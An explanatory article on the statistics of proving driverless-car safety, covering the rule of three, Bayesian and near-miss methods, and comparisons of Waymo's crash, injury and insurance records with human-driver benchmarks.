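In the model, each mile carries a tiny chance p of an injury. The chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−pN) when p is small. This assumes that the injury rate is constant, that injuries are independent and that the machine does not change.

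A machine that injures someone once per million miles on average has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of completing a million miles without injuring anyone. A single injury-free million miles is therefore weak evidence that a machine's injury rate is lower than one per million miles.

To find an upper bound, an assessor works out how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. At the usual 95% confidence level, "surprising" means a probability below 5%. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 0.05 gives rN = 3.0, so

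**upper bound on the rate = 3 / N**

Under the statistical rule of three, a delivery robot that runs for 1,000 hours outside a school without hurting anyone could still have a true rate as high as 3 injuries per 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours without an injury, the bound falls to 0.3 per 1,000 hours.

The bound means that if the rate were above 3 / N, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 / N. To calculate a probability for the rate, the assessor also has to decide how plausible each rate was before the test.

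### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so the distance is now achievable.

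The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Each death raises the requirement, as these figures from the Poisson model show.

| Deaths recorded | Upper bound on the expected number of deaths | Miles needed to rule out a rate above the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.6 billion |

Safe fleets can easily fail the zero-death test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time.

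Less severe outcomes happen more often, so estimating their rates takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for reported crashes.

### Why a large difference shows sooner

The number of miles needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers depends on how much safer it is. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below that of human drivers.

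| Fleet's true death rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 5% below the human rate | 215 billion |
| 20% below | 11 billion |
| 50% below | 1.8 billion |
| 90% below | 435 million |

The first two figures are from Kalra and Paddock. Their formula uses an approximation that is valid only for more than about 30 deaths, so the last two come directly from the Poisson model.

Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths in a billion miles. A fleet that is 5% safer would average 10.4, which is too close to 11 to distinguish because chance alone often moves such a count by three or more. A fleet that is 90% safer would average about one, a difference that would be easy to detect. The gap between the fleet's average and the human average grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the variation due to chance grows only with its square root. Detecting a difference half as large therefore requires roughly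 four times as many miles.

Measuring how safe a fleet is can take much longer than showing that it is safer than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. This makes the risk formula harder to use, because the death rate itself is one of its inputs.

The human rate is uncertain too, but the size of the human sample is rarely the problem. Waymo took a comparison based on 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles and recalculated it with human samples of different sizes. Above 100 million human miles, a larger sample made almost no difference to the confidence interval. Change in the human rate over time is a bigger concern. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that passes the test against an old benchmark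 could fail it against a current one.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some machines have to be far more reliable than cars. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That is about 270 times as strict as the American road death rate, which is one death per 3.7 million hours of driving at 25 miles per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the airliner requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

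By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy as a black box would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

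Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They showed that if an assessor starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run for some period without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. To be even 50% confident that the system will get through the next billion hours without failing, the assessor would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

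Engineers can fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing would show that it hadn't.

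These arguments concern the limits of testing alone before a system enters service. If a company sold a million copies of a robot and each ran continuously, the robots would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. But the public would bear the risk during those months, and the evidence would arrive too late to inform the decision to sell the robots.

Accelerated simulation makes long tests possible in the time available. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible, but argued that doubts then shift to the test set-up and whether it recognises wrong answers. They also objected to people citing their earlier paper for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence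 engineers have about it.

### Using confidence from before the test

The calculation that gives 275 million miles leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it drove. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. However, a full prior contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and when there are few deaths or none, the invented details can determine the answer.

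*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable result.

In their example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate, and the claim to be supported is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. With no deaths, the least favourable case is that the car either only just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than a human. The odds that it meets the goal then change as follows:

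**final odds = starting odds × e^((h − g) × N)**

Here h is the human death rate, g is the goal and N is the number of miles without a death. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's method requires.

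The saving comes entirely from the starting confidence. An assessor who began at 95% would need no miles, so the result depends on how well the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also check how often similar verified systems turned out to be sound. This could work well for a robot arm that stops when someone opens a gate. It is harder to justify for a car in a city, where the backup must still recognise dangerous situations, which usually requires machine learning. Zhao, Robu and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), that justifying strong enough prior beliefs was still an unsolved problem.

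After one death, the method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles with the same 90% confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles. In the least favourable case, a car that meets its goal is that safe. A death is then almost impossible, so it counts heavily against the claim that the car meets the goal. The mileage needed depends heavily on this assumed floor, which nobody can measure. With a floor of one death in 10^12 miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

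A safety monitor in a car can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log records only that the monitor failed and not how, an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

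### Estimating crashes from near misses

A fleet has many more near misses than crashes, so estimating the crash rate from near misses would take much less driving than counting crashes. Extreme value theory is one way to do this. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

For traffic, a common measure of danger is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A crash is a time to collision of zero. Analysts choose a threshold T, such as 1.5 seconds, and count every closer encounter as a near miss. They then fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution, which gives

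**crashes per mile = near misses per mile × (1 + ξT/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

The second factor is the estimated probability that a near miss becomes a crash. The scale σ describes how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down near zero. When ξ is zero, the factor becomes e^(−T/σ).

Small errors in the shape can change the result enormously. Suppose a car has 100 near misses in 100,000 miles, with T at 1.5 and σ at 0.3 seconds.

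| Shape ξ | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With only 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an assessor could not reliably tell these three cases apart. Reporting just the middle estimate would hide most of the uncertainty.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied the method to a 250,000-kilometre field test in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, and their estimate for rear-end collisions matched crash statistics reasonably well. By the rule of three, 250,000 kilometres without a collision would show only that collisions happen less than once every 83,000 kilometres. Rear-end collisions are a favourable case for the method, however, because drivers often follow other cars and a dangerously small gap is easy to measure.

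Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of danger measure significantly changed the conclusions from the data. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), which tests extreme value theory on field data from Volvo cars, uses the Brake Threat Number. This is the braking needed to avoid a collision as a share of the braking the car can deliver. It seems better suited to severe conflicts than time to collision, because one second is plenty of time to brake at walking pace but far too little on a motorway.

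*Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* used near misses to forecast that driverless cars would hit pedestrians 2.3 to 3.7 times per million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet driven as far as Waymo's would have hit at least 1,000 pedestrians, whereas Waymo lists 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries. This doesn't refute the forecast, which used data from other vehicles and includes collisions that hurt nobody. But the gap is wide enough that nobody should apply such a forecast to a different fleet without checking it against that fleet's crashes.

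Extending the curve to zero makes sense only if near misses and crashes have the same causes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the mathematical side of this condition as an assumption that the process is smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. A human driver who follows too closely will have many near misses and occasionally a crash, all for the same reason. But a driverless car that keeps a generous distance from everything it recognises may still mistake an overturned lorry for a bridge and drive into it at full speed, in which case its near misses would give no warning of the crash.

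Littlewood and Strigini raised a more general version of this worry in 1993, arguing that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress becomes too great. Near misses are therefore better evidence about misjudged gaps and late braking than about recognition failures, which may cause many of the worst crashes of a vehicle that drives cautiously.

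### When the miles are not alike

The Poisson model's constant rate can be an average over miles that differ in danger, such as those a fleet drives in sunshine and in fog. This works as long as the conditions vary independently of past crashes and future driving has the same mix of them. A fleet with no injuries in 10 million miles has an upper bound of 0.3 injuries per million miles overall, but if only 100,000 of those miles were in fog, the bound for fog is 30 per million.

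Independence between events is harder to defend for machines than for people, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. If a faulty map sends four cars the wrong way down the same street, the four crashes have one cause. If crashes always came in groups of four, a crash-free record of N miles would put an upper bound of 3 / N per mile on the rate of groups, but 12 / N per mile on the rate of crashes. Similarly, one tense merge can produce dozens of near-miss readings below the threshold, which analysts should count as a single event. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is "only approximate, at best" for decisions that a car's software makes many times a minute.

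Fleets break the assumption of an unchanged system more often than any other. Strictly, the count of miles starts again with each software update. If a company drove 275 million miles without a death but spread them evenly over 20 versions, each version would have about 14 million miles, which alone would rule out only death rates more than 20 times the human rate. Zhao and colleagues defend assuming a constant rate as a first approximation when a separate safety system prevents most accidents and stays the same while the rest of the software changes. That defence doesn't hold for a car whose safety depends mainly on the software that keeps changing.

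## Crash and insurance records of driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough for researchers to count how often the cars hurt people instead of predicting it from near misses or simulations. On city streets, the taxis have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The size of the gap depends heavily on which human drivers researchers compare them with. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the two main sources use human rates that differ by a factor of five. Other companies publish so little about their mileage that outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

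### Building a crash-rate comparison

The comparison needs only four counts:

**rate ratio = (fleet's crashes / fleet's miles) ÷ (human drivers' crashes / human drivers' miles)**

A ratio of 0.5 means that the fleet has half as many crashes per mile as people do.

The fleet's crash data come from reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. The order applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, so for the first four years it required companies to report any physical contact, however slight. The reports therefore include cars that ran over small debris and a car that scraped its underside entering a car park.

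In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting crashes. If nobody is hurt, a company now has to report a crash only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves a single vehicle, or involves the automated car striking something. Waymo (2025) points out in the release notes for its safety data that this makes the crash reports lopsided, because a company must report a driverless taxi nudging the car in front but not the car behind giving the taxi the same nudge. No crash data for human drivers follow this rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its total number of crashes with a figure for human drivers. Companies must still report crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

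No national rule requires companies to report their mileage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, without mileage, an incident count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often it does harm per use. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not.

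The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. For a fair comparison, researchers take both from the places where the fleet operates and exclude road types it doesn't use. The reporting threshold is harder to match. Companies with driverless cars report almost everything, because they have cameras on every car and answer to a regulator. Human drivers often only exchange phone numbers after a minor scrape, and NHTSA estimates that roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes are not reported to police.

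The crash rate reported for driverless cars depends heavily on whether minor contacts are counted. An early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), reported 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, slightly below the 15.5 for human-driven Ubers. Later researchers excluded minor contacts and found a rate of 1.56 for Waymo in the same city, about a ninth of the earlier figure.

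Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Fleet data count crashed vehicles, because the company reports every crash that involves one of its own cars. Comparing a fleet's rate with the national rate of 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost 80% worse.

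### The Insurance Institute's study

The most thorough outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. These covered only 977 incidents, because companies file updates and sometimes two firms report the same crash. The researchers dropped 239 incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

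Three researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the well-known company name on the car. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. A case was settled when at least two of them agreed, and all three discussed the rest. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as reportable.

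Sixty-four of the resulting 159 crashes involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. The table compares these 64 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding interstates and freeways. The Institute gives a 95% interval for the total. The city intervals come from applying the same method to the Institute's city counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
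|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.64) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.26 to 4.1) |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

Anyone can check the total with a calculator. Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, and human drivers had 901,525 in 221,992 million. Dividing one rate by the other gives 0.315. For the interval, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

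**√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125**

The 95% limits lie 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published interval.

The Austin result, which looks bad for Waymo, rests on two crashes. Its interval runs from about a quarter to four times the human rate, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower.

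Pooling the cities barely changed the result, even though Waymo did a third of its driving in San Francisco and human drivers did only an eighth of theirs there. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes, which gives a ratio of 0.33 instead of the pooled 0.32.

San Francisco's human benchmark is only about half that of Phoenix, which is surprising for a dense city. Arizona's threshold for police crash records was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, and according to Waymo's release notes, California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Injuries occurred in 53% of San Francisco's recorded human crashes but only 29% of Phoenix's, as one would expect if many small San Francisco crashes went unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below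 the human rate, so its weak overall result there is probably due more to the human records than to Waymo's driving. But Los Angeles has the same state rules and a benchmark of 4.01, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in the kinds of crash they have as well as the number. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's car hit the other vehicle twice and was hit 13 times, whereas human drivers are in each role equally often, by definition. Per mile, Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to hit someone from behind. They were also 40% less likely to be hit from behind, though the interval for that ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Waymo did worse than human drivers only in crashes with cyclists, at 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

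The gap was wider for injury crashes. Waymo had 14, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.51. In another seven Waymo crashes, either the severity of the injuries was unknown or no injury could be established. Even if all seven hurt someone, and none of the unclear human crashes did, Waymo's rate would still be 72% lower. Nobody died in the 64 crashes, but that is weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

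The main weakness, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, is the judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. They rejected 308 driverless Waymo crashes, and if they had kept them all, Waymo's crash rate would have been 1.8 times the human rate. The two rates would be equal if about 139 of the 308 (45%) had been wrongly rejected.

An error that large seems unlikely. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in other parts of the federal records. They found them in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". If 16% of the rejected Waymo crashes also had such signs, and all of those belong in the count, Waymo has about 113 crashes instead of 64 and a ratio of 0.56. Its advantage would then fall from 68% to 44%, but this is a harsh test, since police can turn up at a crash that nobody would have reported.

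### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes its own comparison every few months. The latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles (which Waymo calls "rider-only") in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through the end of June. Waymo focuses on outcomes that are harder to overlook, rather than reading crash narratives to judge whether each crash was reportable to police.

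| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

Waymo counts a crash no matter who was at fault or who was hurt, even if they were in another vehicle. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison consistent, but if a taxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the taxi's part in the crash is missing from both sets of data.

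The serious-injury result is the most striking but the least precise. The published percentages imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" until it obtains the report, so a late report could raise the count above three.

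The breakdown by crash type is more informative here than in the Institute's study because it covers five times the mileage. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against 169 predicted. These make up nearly half of all its injury crashes, and cautious driving can only partly prevent a car from being hit from behind. Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 predicted, which suggests that the Institute's unfavourable figure for cyclists was due to chance.

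When Waymo announced these results, it said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each prevented crash would have hurt at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is a central estimate and not a minimum. Much of it comes from a reasonable correction that Waymo makes to its human injury benchmark, raising it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.6 per million miles, the reduction to 74%, and the number of crashes avoided to about 510.

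### Why two benchmarks for San Francisco differ fivefold

Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while the Institute uses 1.27. Three differences in method explain most of the gap.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest to remove. The Institute does not adjust human crashes for underreporting. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, Waymo's figure before correction is 0.68 × 6.71, or about 4.6.

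Waymo also weights its benchmark by where its cars drive. Taxis drive mostly in the crowded parts of town, which have more crashes per mile. Waymo's analysts divide each city into cells of about half a square mile and weight each cell's human crash rate by its share of Waymo's driving. In the data up to July 2024, this raised the benchmarks across all cities by 29% for injuries, 18% for airbag deployments and 22% for police-reported crashes. Waymo's release notes don't include the effect for San Francisco, but if it is also about 29%, removing it brings 4.6 down to roughly 3.5.

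The remaining gap, from 3.5 to 1.27, is nearly threefold and probably comes mostly from the area covered. Waymo takes its human data from the counties it serves. The Institute uses the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's cars mostly did not go during the study. Including quiet suburbs along with the city centre lowers the average rate. The Institute may also have missed some crashes, because California's records often lacked coordinates and the researchers had to match city and region names to a map by hand.

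Waymo's choice of area and weighting seems fairer for judging its cars, because any human drivers its taxis replaced would be driving on those streets. The Institute defends its own choice by saying that people drive all over an urban area and that anyone can easily reproduce the area's boundaries. The correction for unreported crashes is less reliable, because it comes from a national estimate and Waymo accepts that reporting may differ between cities.

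The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage but does not reverse it. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the Institute's. The second comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, because it compares all the injuries Waymo knows about in the crowded city with only those that police recorded across the whole region.

### Insurance claims

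Insurance records can capture crashes that police records miss, because a driver who gets hurt or has a car wrecked has a reason to claim whether or not an officer attended. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on one such study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), which covers 25.3 million driverless miles. It compares liability claims against Waymo with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

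Human Progress quotes the counts. The last column shows the range of reductions consistent with the small number of Waymo claims, if the baseline is treated as exact.

| Type of claim | Waymo claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Waymo's cars are new and many human drivers' cars are old, which could skew comparisons of crash rates. The study therefore also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better brakes and more driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The newer human-driven cars did better than the average human-driven car, but by much less than Waymo did.

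A liability claim is made against the party blamed for a crash. If a van runs into the back of a stopped Waymo taxi, the passengers will normally claim from the van's insurer, so the claim does not appear in Waymo's record. Claims therefore measure the harm a driver is held responsible for, whereas the crash comparisons measure all harm in crashes the driver is involved in. This makes claims useful for judging driving quality but incomplete as an estimate of total harm, because a car that brakes oddly could raise the number of injuries without attracting many claims.

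Waymo (2024) called the study robust evidence that it had no responsibility for the vast majority of its collisions. This slightly overstates the data, because claims take time to arrive and settle, and both injury claims were still open when the study appeared. People may also be quicker to claim against a rich company than against another driver, which would make Waymo's record look worse than it is. Two injury claims are too few to be strong evidence alone, but they agree with the crash data, which has different sources of error.

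### What the mix of crashes reveals

Most companies don't publish mileage, so Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, asked a question that doesn't require it, which is whether automated cars have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. Jang gathered 828 federal reports from 2021 to 2024, from every company that filed them, and compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign a crash type to each narrative.

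Two differences between driverless and human crashes held for every way of choosing which crashes to include. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had a share of driverless crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. The ratio was similar with Waymo left out, but few crashes then remained and the interval ran from 0 to 45.

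The share of crashes of each type doesn't indicate whether a fleet is safe, because the shares would be the same if the fleet had ten times as many crashes of every type. But Waymo's own crash rates fell most at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, which is consistent with what Jang found using a different method.

The turning result is less certain than the single-vehicle one. Jang could check the model's single-vehicle labels against coded fields in the reports, and the labelling errors made the difference look smaller than it was. No coded field identifies a turn across another car's path. A rougher check, based on whether either vehicle was turning, supported the result in most comparisons, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive.

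The study also found pitfalls in the federal files, including the use of towing as a sign of a severe crash, which is common among analysts. In Jang's full set of 2,450 reports, up to 2026, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The automated car was usually the one standing still, so damage doesn't explain the difference. Companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. Counting every tow as severe made reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of those reversing crashes remained in the severe group.

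Injury counts are also hard to compare because many driverless cars are empty. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but 52% of the driverless cars in Jang's reports had nobody on board. Among the more serious crashes, someone got hurt in 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars, 44% of those with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

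The Institute's 64 crashes allow a rough correction for empty cars. Waymo's car was empty in 31 of them, and 6 of those crashes caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people inside. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as the other 33 did, there would have been about 29 injury or possible-injury crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be 66% below the human rate, instead of 75% below it on the same definition.

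Whether to correct for empty cars depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless taxi should want the correction, because their car will have a passenger. A city that wants to know how many people get hurt on its streets should leave it out, because having no one in the car to injure is a real benefit. Waymo also replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars account for only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

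A final problem is that the companies write the narratives themselves. Jang used the coded points of contact to identify 26 crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle. The language model was told to judge by the contact alone, but after reading the companies' narratives it agreed in only 7 of the 26. Jang therefore used the coded fields for his rear-end result. In another test, the model changed its verdict in 14% of cases on whether a crash was reportable when only the company's name was changed.

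Omissions in the narratives are as much of a problem as slant. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, the model judged 18% not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by checking the airbag field, but they otherwise relied on the same narratives, whose wording can sway people too. Jang's method classed 26.8% of the Institute's set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the Institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the rate ratio would go from 0.32 to 0.39.

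Analysts can also accidentally leave out a whole company's driverless crashes, because companies record the type of driver differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none", whereas Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023, entered a remote operator. An analyst who searches for "none" to find driverless crashes will get 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

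### Objections and replies

Waymo supplies its own mileage figure and benefits from a large one, but its 64 crashes would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it declared. A threefold exaggeration would be hard to hide because Waymo also reports miles to California's utilities regulator. Missing crash reports are a more realistic concern. NHTSA took action against Cruise for failing to report fully a crash involving a pedestrian. NHTSA can also investigate Waymo, and people hit by its cars can sue, but no outside body checks every crash.

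The two main studies are also less independent than they look. They use the same miles and the same federal reports, so an error in that data would affect both. Teoh and Kidd also helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies, though the checklist is sensible and the Institute has no obvious reason to favor Waymo.

Others object that the human benchmark is too easy because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. David Harkey, the Institute's president, mentions impaired and drowsy drivers when explaining why driverless cars come out safer. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both replies are fair, the first because a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should care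 about the drivers it has.

But the objection still applies to a careful person choosing between driving home and calling a taxi. Such a person is closer to NIEON, the always attentive driver in Waymo's simulations, than to the average driver. The crash records don't show that Waymo's cars would be safer than such a driver, and Teoh and colleagues say that a fleet isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than humans.

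All the crash-rate figures above exclude freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas happened and where higher speeds make a mistake more dangerous. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the Institute's study, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The researchers also removed freeways from the human data, so the comparison is fair for ordinary streets.

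Even with freeways excluded, Waymo's cars and human drivers used different mixes of roads. In the Institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. About a fifth of human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. This difference could raise or lower the ratio, because slow streets have more junctions and pedestrians per mile but crashes there tend to be less severe. Waymo's weighting by area partly corrects for this. It can't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages, and a taxi fleet that works late probably faces more risk than the benchmark allows for.

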